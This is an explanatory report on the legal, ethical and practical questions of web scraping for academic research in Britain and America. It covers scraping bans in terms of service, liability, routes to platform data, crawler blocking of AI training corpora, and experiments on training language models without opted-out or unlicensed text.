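Fiesler, Beard and Keegan (2020), in *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, counted how many social media sites restrict data collection. They took the 165 sites on Wikipedia's list of social networks in October 2017 and kept the 116 that were still running, had terms of service and appeared in at least one published paper. Two researchers read and classified the terms as they stood that November, using machine translation for those not in English. The average document was 5,520 words long.

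Of the 116 sites, 91 restricted data collection. Some did so in more than one way: 63 banned automated collection, 47 banned data collection but did not name a method, 24 required permission, and 14 banned copying by hand. A ban on copying by hand cannot be meant to protect a site's servers, so the operators of those 14 sites presumably do not want anyone to have the data.

The wording was often hard to interpret. Some sites banned "spiders" and others "crawlers" or "scrapers", with no sign that they meant different things. The terms at 32 sites referred specifically to personal data, usually without defining it clearly. Only four sites mentioned the purpose of collection. Two of them, Ning and GovLoop, exempted search engines and non-commercial archives that behaved well, and reserved the right to decide what that meant. No site exempted academic research, and FetLife, a social network for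 people interested in kink, expressly required written consent for it.

These figures are from 2017, before platforms began to worry about AI companies collecting their data, and nobody seems to have repeated the count. The sample left out Reddit, which researchers use heavily, and gave tiny sites the same weight as Facebook.

Fiesler and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on a site's terms of service alone to decide whether collecting its data is ethical. Most terms do not cover what matters ethically, such as whose data it is, how sensitive it is and what the researcher wants it for. For example, a site might have no rule against collecting photographs of faces, but its users could still object strongly to a study that tried to infer their sexual orientation from the photographs. A ban on collecting data may also protect only a company that does not want to be studied.

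### What researchers and ethics boards think

Jessica Vitak and two colleagues surveyed 263 people who study online data and reported in 2016 that they found no consensus on whether researchers must obey a site's terms. According to Fiesler and colleagues, the most common ethical test among researchers is whether the data is public, though researchers do not agree on what "public" means.

Vitak and another team then surveyed staff at 59 American institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that approve research on people. Only a third of them thought boards should review scraping studies, and 5% thought researchers should get consent before scraping. These answers do not show how many boards would approve a project that breaks a site's terms.

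No newer survey on these questions seems to exist. Brown and colleagues know of no systematic study of how boards judge scraping, although anecdotes suggest that boards vary widely. A Boston researcher therefore cannot assume that her board will approve a project that another university's board approved.

The people whose posts are collected may view the collection differently from both groups. In a 2018 study, Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes found that few Twitter users knew that researchers used public tweets. How users felt about this depended on what the tweets contained, who was doing the research and what the research was about.

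### The questions Brown and colleagues ask

*Web Scraping for Research*, which Brown and colleagues published in *Big Data & Society* in November 2025, is a guide for social scientists at American universities. It covers legal, ethical, institutional and scientific questions, and its preprint comes with a checklist for researchers to complete in writing before they start.

Their legal advice to researchers is to identify every contract that applies and exactly which actions would count as accepting it. Crawling pages that anyone can read without logging in carries much less risk. Researchers should also consider how the crawl could harm the platform, since real damage makes a lawsuit more likely and more expensive.

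Their ethical advice is to ask whether people would expect a researcher to read what they wrote, and to take particular care with children and vulnerable groups. Consent can be less useful than it seems, because a volunteer who shares her social media feed also shares posts by friends who have not consented.

A researcher may decide not to crawl at all for scientific reasons. If she scrapes search results on X, she cannot tell which posts the platform left out, so she cannot know what the sample represents. The site may also change its layout during the study and break the scraper. Brown and colleagues recommend choosing a small, well-defined group in advance, such as every candidate in an election, and collecting all of its posts.

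The legally safest method is not always the best scientifically. A crawler that never logs in avoids most contract problems but does not collect the personalised feeds that users see. The Markup, an American news organisation, solved this problem in its study of Facebook by recruiting a panel of users from across the country and installing collection tools connected to their accounts. This method let it correct for under-represented groups but cost far more than a crawl.

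Brown and colleagues think researchers can almost never remove all legal risk without damaging their research, so they should aim to manage it. They warn that excessive caution will leave academics behind companies that already scrape routinely. This is a good argument for a university with its own lawyers, but less persuasive for a doctoral student, who has no legal budget and may need to finish her thesis before a dispute ends.

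### Who would be liable

Ethics approval does not mean a project is legally safe, because IRBs check compliance with the rules on human subjects and generally do not assess the risk of a lawsuit from a platform. The university's general counsel can assess that risk, but Brown and colleagues point out that this office exists to protect the university. They suggest that a researcher with a risky project consider hiring her own lawyer, or ask an outside group such as the Knight Institute for help.

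In both countries, an employer is generally liable for copyright infringement that an employee commits in the course of her job. The employee is liable too, and the copyright owner can choose whom to sue. A student is often not an employee, so the university may be able to deny responsibility for what she did. Liability for breach of contract depends mainly on who accepted the website's terms.

American state universities have a further protection against copyright claims. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the Supreme Court held that copyright owners cannot sue states for damages under the statute Congress had passed to allow such suits. This may leave university staff more exposed, because an owner who cannot get damages from a state university has more reason to sue the professor personally.

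Individuals can also face criminal liability even if the website does not want a prosecution. In 2011, federal prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, under the CFAA for using a script to download millions of academic articles from the database JSTOR through MIT's network. JSTOR had already settled with him. He died by suicide in 2013, before the trial. *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's newer charging policy make a similar case less likely, particularly over public pages, but Swartz had also worked around attempts to block him.

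Before starting a crawl, a researcher can reduce these risks by asking the university to confirm in writing that it knows about the crawl and will defend her. A supervisor should not ask a student to open an account in the student's own name for the project.

### University guidance in Britain and America

British universities can give researchers fairly definite instructions because section 29A has fixed conditions. The University of Sheffield, in *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, tells staff and students never to share the copies they make under the exception and not to bypass log-ins, CAPTCHAs or paywalls. It treats terms aimed directly at stopping mining as unenforceable, but expects researchers to follow rate limits and use an access key where a provider requires one.

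Sheffield does allow a little sharing under a separate licence from the Copyright Licensing Agency, which collects fees for publishers and authors. A researcher could send a couple of journal articles or a book chapter to a partner at another licensed British university, but could not use the licence to share a corpus of half a million articles.

LSE gives the same advice about sharing and technical restrictions but is stricter about keeping copies. It says the exception covers only the period of analysis, after which researchers need another exception or a licence. Sheffield considers it generally low-risk to keep secure private copies to verify results, unless the provider's terms require deletion. Sheffield's advice seems to fit section 29A better.

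LSE is more relaxed than Sheffield about generative AI. It accepts that putting library content into an AI tool can count as computational analysis, provided the tool does not store the content or train on it. Sheffield tells researchers to check the supplier's contract first, even when they use an AI app that the university has approved.

Both universities wrote their guidance mainly for people mining library databases. Neither tells a researcher what to do if a social network forbids scraping, or whether the university would pay her legal costs if the network sued her.

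American universities cannot offer an equivalent list, because fair use depends on the facts of each project, and they have tended to offer training instead. In 2020, for example, the library at the University of California, Berkeley led a federally funded course that taught researchers and librarians about copyright, contracts, privacy and ethics in text mining. Such training helps researchers ask better questions, but they do not learn from it what their own university will permit.

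### The NYU Ad Observatory

Facebook's dispute with researchers at New York University shows why a favourable court ruling may not be enough. In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues released Ad Observer, a browser plug-in for studying political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed the plug-in, which copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why each person had seen each one. Facebook's public archive did not include that targeting information.

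That October, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook told the team to stop and to delete the data it had collected, because Facebook's terms banned automated collection. The researchers refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. The plug-in could still run in volunteers' browsers, but the team lost access to Facebook's advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, which it needed for other studies. Facebook did not sue, so no court considered whether the terms were enforceable or whether the project was in the public interest.

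Facebook said it was protecting privacy, because the plug-in collected information about people who had never agreed to take part. It cited a privacy order that the Federal Trade Commission had imposed on it in 2019. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose advertisements were already public. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, then wrote to Facebook that the order did not bar it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

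Levine's letter refuted the argument that Facebook had no choice, but Facebook could still choose whom to admit. Plug-ins can also pass some of the legal risk to the volunteers who install them. Brown and colleagues note that these volunteers have usually accepted the platform's terms, so the platform could accuse them of breaking those terms.

### A legal safe harbour for research

In 2018, the Knight Institute asked Facebook to add a "safe harbour" to its terms that would let journalists and researchers scrape in the public interest if they protected users' privacy. Others want legislatures to create a safe harbour that applies to every platform.

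The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce is a group of experts funded by the UK's public research agency. Its interim report, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026), describes scraping as a "legal grey area" that exposes researchers and their institutions to lawsuits, and asks the ICO for authoritative guidance. The final report, published in September 2026, also identifies a statutory safe harbour as a medium-term option, as its lead author explains in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026).

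The argument for a safe harbour is that platforms should not be able to choose who investigates them. Governments now require platforms to protect children and remove illegal content, and somebody independent has to check whether the platforms' measures work. Guidance would help cautious universities approve projects but, unlike a statute, it could not stop a platform from suing.

Platforms have two main replies, one about privacy and one about security. On privacy, they can cite Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. The initial research purpose did not protect those users from how their data was later used. On security, a platform cannot easily distinguish a university's crawler from one harvesting email addresses for fraud, and criminals would have an incentive to pose as academics if researchers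 had a right of access.

Both objections are better reasons to attach conditions to a safe harbour than to refuse one. A law could require ethics approval, secure storage, a registered crawler and a modest request rate, and remove protection from anyone who passed the data on. Registration would also help platforms recognise the researchers. Data could still leak, but platforms and data brokers already hold the same posts under looser conditions.

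Protection from lawsuits would not have kept the NYU team from losing its accounts. A safe harbour that covered such a case would also have to limit a platform's freedom to exclude researchers, which would interfere much more with how the platform runs its business.

Neither country has passed such a law. In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, according to Boutopoulou. Under the 2023 version, researchers would have submitted proposals to the National Science Foundation, and these could have led to an order for a platform to supply data. That bill and several others with similar provisions failed to pass.

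### Official routes to platform data

A research interface, or API, supplies data in a consistent format with the platform's permission. It avoids most of the legal problems of scraping, but the platform decides what to include and can withdraw it. Until 2023, Twitter gave approved academics ten million tweets a month for free. It then charged $5,000 a month for one million tweets, or $42,000 for 50 million. In its *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics complains that platforms often share only part of their data and revoke access with little notice.

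With data donation, people request their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers. These records can show what users actually saw. Megan Wood, a researcher on the long-running Born in Bradford health study, explains in the taskforce's interim report that surveys show how long children say they spend online but not what they look at. Donated records could provide that information. The UK has a Smart Data Donation Service to support this work. But recruiting a reliable sample is expensive, and people who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse.

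Researchers can also buy a licence, or use one that their library has bought. A licence can give them the permission they need, but the owner may set conditions on how they use the results. Sheffield warns researchers about terms that restrict how they reuse their own analysis, because these could prevent them from publishing openly as their funder requires.

EU law goes further. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let qualifying researchers study publicly accessible data, potentially by scraping. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request non-public data (RPC, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*, 2026). The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, but Brown and colleagues note that the Act does not expressly exclude researchers based elsewhere. In December 2025 the European Commission fined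 X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The UK government can create a similar right but has not done so. Section 125 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added section 154A to the Online Safety Act, and it has been fully in force since 20 August 2025, according to *Information for research about online safety matters*. Section 154A lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give researchers information. Ofcom, the communications regulator, says in *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* that the government can create this framework "if it chooses to do so".

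In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had not yet published a consultation on the regulations (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). In June the taskforce complained that there was still no plan to implement Ofcom's recommendations. No regulations appear to exist as of early December, so British researchers cannot yet demand anything under the power.

*Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's policy project, objects that "online safety matters" could cover a very wide range of data, and calls the introduction of the EU's scheme "fraught". For researchers, the phrase may be too narrow. It would probably cover a study of abuse aimed at migrants, but perhaps not one of how people discuss migration.

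Ofcom has separate powers to demand data for its own work. In October 2026 TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge to Ofcom's requests for large amounts of data on how they moderate harmful content (Hudson, 2026, *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*). The ruling does not give academics access to the data.

The taskforce's largest proposal is an independent statutory body that would approve researchers and manage their access to data that platforms hold privately. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) lists this alongside scraping and data donation as one of three complementary routes. The body would spare each university from negotiating with each platform, but it would take years to build and need funding.

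### A forum that forbids scraping

Suppose the Leeds and Boston groups want to study how people talk about migration on a public forum run by an American company. Anyone can read the posts without an account. The forum's terms, linked at the foot of each page, forbid scraping, and both groups have read them. The forum offers no research interface and is too small for the EU's rules on large platforms. Public grants pay for the study.

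| Decision | Leeds group | Boston group |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ban on scraping prevent the crawl? | Probably not, because section 29A overrides it | Possibly, because they know the terms and preemption is uncertain |
| What excuses the copying? | Section 29A | Fair use |
| What must they do about privacy first? | Assess the risks, publish a notice and plan to remove names | Ask the IRB, which will probably find the study exempt or outside its remit |
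| Can they give the full posts to another scholar? | No | Probably, under restrictions |
| Could they accept a sponsor that wants a product? | No, not if they rely on section 29A | Yes, with a somewhat weaker fair use defence |

The best plan is for Leeds to run the crawl using code sent from Boston, because Leeds has the stronger legal argument against the forum's terms and cannot send the posts to Boston. If the forum has two million posts, with 20 on each page, a crawler that waits ten seconds between requests will take about 12 days. The crawler should not log in, and should identify the university and give a contact address.

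The Leeds group is in a weaker position than the Boston group on computer misuse, because the UK offence depends on the company's consent. A considerate researcher might ask the company for permission first, but this is awkward for the Leeds group because a refusal would count against it. Fiesler and colleagues suggest asking a community's moderators or members what its users expect. That would help both groups decide whether the study is fair to the people who wrote the posts, though a volunteer moderator cannot usually consent on the company's behalf.

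If the company writes to object halfway through, Leeds should stop the crawler and take legal advice. It can still analyse the posts it has already copied under section 29A, but the groups may have to limit their conclusions to the part of the forum they collected.

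## What the rules do to machine-learning datasets

Few researchers who train language models crawl the web themselves. They usually download a corpus filtered from Common Crawl's archive, such as C4, RefinedWeb or Dolma. When websites block crawlers, these researchers find out only when the next version of the corpus contains less news or fewer forum posts.

### The 2024 baseline

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, measured how quickly websites were closing to crawlers. They studied the nearly 4,000 web domains that supplied the most text to the training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, along with a random sample of 10,000 others. For each site, they collected monthly copies of the robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Wayback Machine, the Internet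 Archive's public collection of old web pages.

A site's text counted as restricted if its robots.txt file completely blocked at least one of the crawlers studied, which belonged to five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. On that measure, sites restricted about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites changed most, restricting nearly 45% of the news text from the largest domains, up from 3%.

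Terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did. About 45% of C4 came from sites whose terms limited crawling or AI use. This estimate is much less certain than the one for robots.txt, because software classified the terms and a sample of a few thousand sites represented millions. The estimate for RefinedWeb was 53%, plus or minus 30 percentage points. These restrictions matter less to the Leeds group than to a company, because section 29A makes such bans unenforceable against non-commercial research.

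The robots.txt figures measure what site owners asked for, and they overstate how much text an academic would have lost. A site that blocked only OpenAI counted as restricted, although a university crawler could still fetch every page. Of the text in C4's largest domains, 25.9% was on sites that blocked OpenAI, 13.3% on sites that blocked Common Crawl, and 3.2% on sites that blocked the Internet Archive. The blocks did not remove any text from C4, which dates from a crawl in April 2019. They affect later crawls, so a researcher who respects them gets a corpus that is increasingly out of date, particularly on current events.

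### Measurements since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count on the same domains, but others have measured blocking in different ways. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular websites in August and September 2025. Of these, 10.6% fully blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, as did 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 25.2% of the top thousand. These are shares of sites, not of text, so they can't be compared with the 2024 figures to show a trend.

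Newspapers block crawlers much more often. The UK government's economic impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites an estimate that 79% of top news sites have some protection against AI scraping, but notes that estimates vary.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that 82.1% of 569 start-up websites did not mention any of 14 AI crawlers in robots.txt. The other 17.9% named at least one, though not necessarily to block it. Only three sites blocked a crawler that feeds an AI search engine. Start-ups have less reason than newspapers to block these crawlers, because a start-up wants chatbots to mention its product, whereas a newspaper can lose a visit when a chatbot answers a reader's question.

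So most websites are still open to AI crawlers. The closed ones are disproportionately the popular, professionally written sites that developers most want.

### Why owners block crawlers

These blocks began to rise sharply in the summer of 2023, just after OpenAI announced GPTBot. Neither Parliament nor Congress had changed the law on copying, so the timing suggests that copyright law did not cause the rise. Site owners had learned what AI companies were doing with their pages, and they could now block OpenAI's crawler by naming it in robots.txt.

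Many site owners also had data to sell. Reddit began requiring crawlers to get authorisation, and signed licensing deals with OpenAI and Google. Some news outlets block the popular AI crawlers except the one run by a company that has a licence. Other owners may be worried about the load on their servers. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) links the newest restrictions to automated traffic that rivals human traffic.

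The law probably affects blocking indirectly. An owner who could count on copyright to get paid would have less reason to block crawlers. EU law also gives legal effect to a machine-readable opt-out, so a British publisher may be writing its robots.txt file partly to opt out under EU law. Both points are inferences, because the counts of blocked crawlers don't show why owners blocked them.

### Researchers and archives caught by the blocks

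Longpre and colleagues found that the growing list of AI crawlers had led many website owners to block every crawler, including those of universities, instead of naming each one. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) found 71 domains that did this among the sites it examined. By November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* had joined the publishers that disallow all bots by default, according to Deck.

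A default block changes a researcher's position more than a longer blacklist would, because she now has to ask for an exception, whereas a newspaper previously had to object to her crawler specifically. The publisher may have nobody whose job is to answer such requests. The number of academic projects that have failed for this reason is unknown.

The side effects are clearer in the case of the Internet Archive. In 2024, among sites that blocked at least one of the organisations that Longpre and colleagues tracked, 83% blocked Common Crawl but only 32% blocked the Internet Archive. Many owners seemed willing to let a library crawl their sites. Since then, publishers have come to see the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine as a way for AI companies to collect their articles indirectly.

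Lozo (2026) reported in April that 241 sites were refusing the Internet Archive's crawler. A month later, Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, counted over 340 local outlets, including papers from the McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune chains. The two counts may cover different sites, so they do not show that 100 more sites began restricting the crawler in a month. The *New York Times* blocks the archive's crawlers outright. It objects that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies "unfettered access" to its work, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

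No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles this way. Publishers could fairly answer that such copying would be hard to detect and impossible to undo. Still, the harm they fear is so far unproven, while the archive certainly has gaps that nobody can fill later.

The gaps already affect research on crawling. Longpre and colleagues relied on the Wayback Machine for every old robots.txt file in their audit. A Swiss team that did a similar study a year later had to leave the *Guardian* out of its timeline because it could not retrieve the newspaper's files from the archive.

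### Training without the opted-out sites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model gets worse when its developers respect opt-outs. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl, and removed every document from a site that, by January 2025, blocked any of the crawlers on their list. This removed 8% of the text. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full corpus and the other using the reduced version.

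On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% and the one trained without opted-out data averaged 42.8%. The second model scored five points higher on one test, Winogrande, but averaged about 0.3 points lower across the other nine. Differences this small are probably noise, and Fan and colleagues conclude that complying with opt-outs does almost no harm to a model's general knowledge.

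The team then removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which cut the corpus by roughly another 4%. The average hardly changed, at 42.6%. The model did no worse even on questions about politics and changing facts, where news articles ought to help, probably because other websites repeat what newspapers report and often republish the articles. After the team removed the *New York Times* site, 0.27% of the remaining documents still shared a long passage with one of its articles, compared with 0.35% before. A publisher's opt-out therefore achieves less than the publisher might hope, because it covers only the publisher's own site and not copies elsewhere.

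In medicine, by contrast, adding pages from sites that had opted out raised test scores. The team trained a model only on permitted pages until the last stage of a run of 1.7 trillion tokens, then added the opted-out medical pages. The model scored 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, and 46.9% on a test of health and science claims. A model that finished on permitted pages alone scored 61.4% and 44.5%. In a much shorter run the PubMedQA score did not improve, so the benefit may appear only after long training. Medicine may differ from news because specialist knowledge has fewer free substitutes. British universities can often mine medical journals under section 29A, but companies need licences.

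The experiment could understate the drawbacks of compliance for two reasons. First, both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison shows the effect of losing certain kinds of page but not the effect of having less text. Second, Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so even the "full" corpus lacked pages from sites that had already blocked it. The models were also tiny by current standards. Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap grows with larger models or as more sites opt out.

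### Training only on openly licensed text

A stricter approach is to use only text whose owners have given everyone permission to reuse it, or whose copyright has expired. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents an eight-terabyte dataset of such text from 30 sources, including open-access papers, US government documents, old books, computer code, Wikipedia and UK parliamentary debates. The dataset excludes text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

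To find open text on the ordinary web, the team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons licence, the most common kind of open licence. Such a licence may cover only a single photograph on the page, while the author keeps all rights in the text, so team members checked the thousand largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They also rejected whole collections because of "license laundering", where someone posts another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant. They warn that some mislabelled material probably remains.

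To test the Common Pile, its developers trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters. They trained the first on one trillion tokens and compared it with five models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama model, that had been trained on unlicensed text. Comma did best on more than half the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and especially on code, but weaker on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. The Common Pile contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport, where people tend to write about everyday things.

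The second model was trained on two trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2. To reach that many tokens, the team had to repeat its data, using some sources as many as 16 times. The results may therefore understate how well a model could perform with a better mixture of the same corpus. The repetition also shows how quickly open text runs out. Qwen3, an Alibaba model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests.

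In a smaller experiment, the team compared the quality of several corpora by training identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on the three rival open corpora on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered corpus of unlicensed web pages, did best on most tests. Using only open text therefore makes a model weaker, mainly in everyday knowledge, but developers can still produce a useful one.

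It is unknown whether this holds for today's leading models, which are far larger than any model in these experiments. Comma was also compared with models from 2023 and 2024, not with current ones. The comparison is more encouraging for university groups, which can seldom afford to train anything larger than Comma.

Openly licensed text is harder to find in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest openly licensed collection in German, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. Matching the number of tokens in Comma's shorter training run would take more than six passes through the whole collection. *Common Corpus* (2025) covers more languages, partly by including books and periodicals old enough to be out of copyright. Many of these date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so they are excellent for historical research but less useful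 for training a model on modern medicine.

### What researchers publish

The Common Pile's makers could release the corpus along with the code and models. Researchers who use unlicensed text often can't safely release their corpora. The Common Pile is named after the Pile, an older, separate corpus that rights holders got taken offline by using takedown notices, which ask a host to remove infringing material. The pirated books in Books3 are no longer available from their original host either.

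Withdrawing a dataset mainly harms researchers who want to use it later. It doesn't affect the models that developers have already trained on it or the copies that people have already downloaded. To find out whether a model has memorised a book, or whether a test question was in its training data, researchers need to search the text that the model was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues list memorisation and data auditing among the research that public corpora make possible. A takedown can therefore make a model harder to investigate without making it any less available, though this does not excuse piracy.

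Some corpora stay online under an open licence that covers the collection as a whole but not the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. Dolma and FineWeb, for example, use one called ODC-By. If the Leeds group relied on that licence to republish part of Dolma, it could still be infringing the rights of everyone whose pages it included.

The group has several ways to publish its migration study. The choice affects how well anyone else can check it:

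| What the group offers | UK copyright position | What another researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of every article | Not allowed without the owners' permission | Repeat everything |
| A list of article addresses | Usually low risk | Repeat the study with the pages that survive |
| Word counts for each article | Low risk, if nobody could rebuild the text | Repeat the counting but not the cleaning |
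| A service that runs other people's code on the group's computers | Probably allowed, if only results leave | Repeat everything, while the service lasts |
| The trained classifier | Probably allowed, if it contains no copies | Test the classifier but not its training |

Dataset makers usually compromise by publishing a list of addresses, as LAION does with its image links, but links stop working over time. A 2024 Pew Research Center study, cited by the Internet Archive, found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. The archive's analysis found that the Wayback Machine had saved about 15% of the pages that would otherwise have vanished.

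If a list of 100,000 addresses decayed at the same rate, 38,000 would be dead after ten years. The Wayback Machine might supply 5,700 of those articles, and the other 32,300 would be lost. News pages may disappear faster or slower than the average page in Pew's sample. The losses are also unlikely to be random. When a local newspaper closes, its whole archive can go offline, so someone repeating the study might find fewer local papers and get a different result for that reason alone. Hundreds of local outlets now restrict the Internet Archive, so it may be able to supply fewer of their pages in future.

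Because the UK bans transferring copies, Leeds cannot give a scholar the articles that are no longer online, even if it has all 100,000 on its server. It can publish a digital fingerprint of each article, a short code computed from the text. The scholar can then check whether a page she downloads matches the one the group analysed, but she still cannot recover a page that has gone.

Running a secure service avoids the problem, but somebody has to pay for it after the grant ends, so the obstacle is as much financial as legal. Some researchers also keep data back when no statute requires it, out of caution or to stay ahead of rivals.

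### Where developers train their models

The UK government does not know of any frontier models being trained in British data centres. British staff help to develop such models, and this work was worth about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. But the step that involves copying billions of pages happens elsewhere. The government concludes that the present law "effectively prohibits" companies from training foundation models in the country.

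Its evidence for that is weaker than the phrase implies. British companies produced around 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. But copyright law did not become stricter during that time, and if anything Parliament relaxed it by introducing section 29A in 2014. Leading models now need more text, so an old rule may now be a bigger obstacle than it used to be. They also need more computers and electricity, and the government accepts that these needs may also explain the decline.

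Surveys suggest that copyright is one concern among several. About a third of British AI start-ups say they are considering a move abroad, mainly for funding and access to a larger market. Fewer mention regulation (just over 10%), which covers much more than copyright. A company with a data centre in Texas would have little reason to move its training to the UK even if Parliament changed the law.

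Smaller British developers mostly do not train such models from scratch. They fine-tune models trained by American or Chinese companies, which means training them further on a more specialised dataset to suit a particular task. The UK government says that start-ups, university researchers and spin-outs often do this work in the UK, where British copyright law applies to every copy they make. It thinks the law may therefore affect them more than it affects the largest companies, though it also says it needs better evidence.

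Such a group could rent an American server in minutes, but its other costs would be higher. A Leeds spin-out that had already collected its articles in Britain would have to collect them again from the US, because the copying in Britain needs its own legal justification. It would also need a US lawyer's advice on fair use, and British rules on personal data could still apply. A company that plans to spend £100 million on training can absorb those costs, but for a company with four employees they may exceed the cost of the whole project.

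A university that does only non-commercial research has less reason to move, unless it wants more freedom to share its corpus.

### The UK's legal-deposit web archive

Britain already has a national crawl. Since 1662 English law has required publishers to deposit copies of what they print, a system known as legal deposit. Since 2013 it has also covered electronic publications, including websites. Six libraries, five in the UK and one in Dublin, crawl the British web under this law. They collect sites that have a server in the UK or show other signs that their content was made there. They leave out private groups on social media and pages that contain only sound or film.

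By 2023 the collection held millions of websites, billions of files and 1.3 petabytes of data, according to the Bodleian Libraries' *Everything Forever*. That is perhaps an eighth the size of Common Crawl's archive, but the libraries chose its contents to represent a whole country. It includes over 100 curated collections on subjects such as Brexit and the Covid-19 pandemic. It would be close to ideal for a study of how British newspapers portray migrants.

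The Leeds group can hardly use the electronic legal deposit material. The British Library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026) explains that people may view it only on the libraries' premises and may not make digital copies, even by photographing the screen. *User access*, the libraries' own guidance, explains that the 2013 regulations allow only one reader in each library to view the same work at a time. At one minute per page, a researcher would need about 48 working weeks to read 100,000 pages.

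Section 29A probably does not help, because its override rule removes only contractual restrictions and these come from legislation. So the Leeds group may copy a page from a newspaper's live website for analysis, even if the newspaper's terms forbid it, but may not copy the same page from the national library.

When the archive opened, the BBC's *UK web archive goes live but not online* reported that it followed a decade of legal wrangling between the British Library and publishers. Publishers reasonably worried that a free online copy could replace the original, since the libraries collect their work without needing permission. That worry justifies keeping the pages off the open web, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a researcher from running a program inside the library and leaving with a table of word counts, because nobody would read the table in place of a newspaper.

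A cyber-attack in October 2023 took the archive's website offline, and the outage has since been a bigger obstacle than the law. The archive's lead curator wrote in January 2026 that the library hoped to restore it towards the middle of the year (Bingham 2026, *The UK Web Archive*). Electronic journals and books from before the attack returned to the reading rooms in April, but the web archive did not.

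The crawlers have kept running throughout, and curators are still adding sites. The curators have also started to publish datasets that describe what is in some collections, such as the one on the 2010 general election. These include notes on how the curators chose the sites and what biases to expect. Researchers can download these descriptions at home, but not the archived pages.
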